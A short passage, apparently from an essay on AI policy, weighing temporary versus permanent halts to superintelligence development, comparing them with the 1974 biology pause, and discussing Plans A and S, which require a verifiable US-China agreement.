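These arguments are stronger against a permanent halt than against the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which would end once AI development could proceed without catastrophic risks. Biologists also ended their 1974 pause once they had achieved its purpose, a set of safety rules. But nobody knows how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. If it took fifty years, a temporary halt would face most of the same problems as a permanent one.

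Plan A and Plan S are also similar in that both need an agreement between the United States and China and a way to check that neither side is cheating. Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and would accept either plan as the result of negotiations. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.
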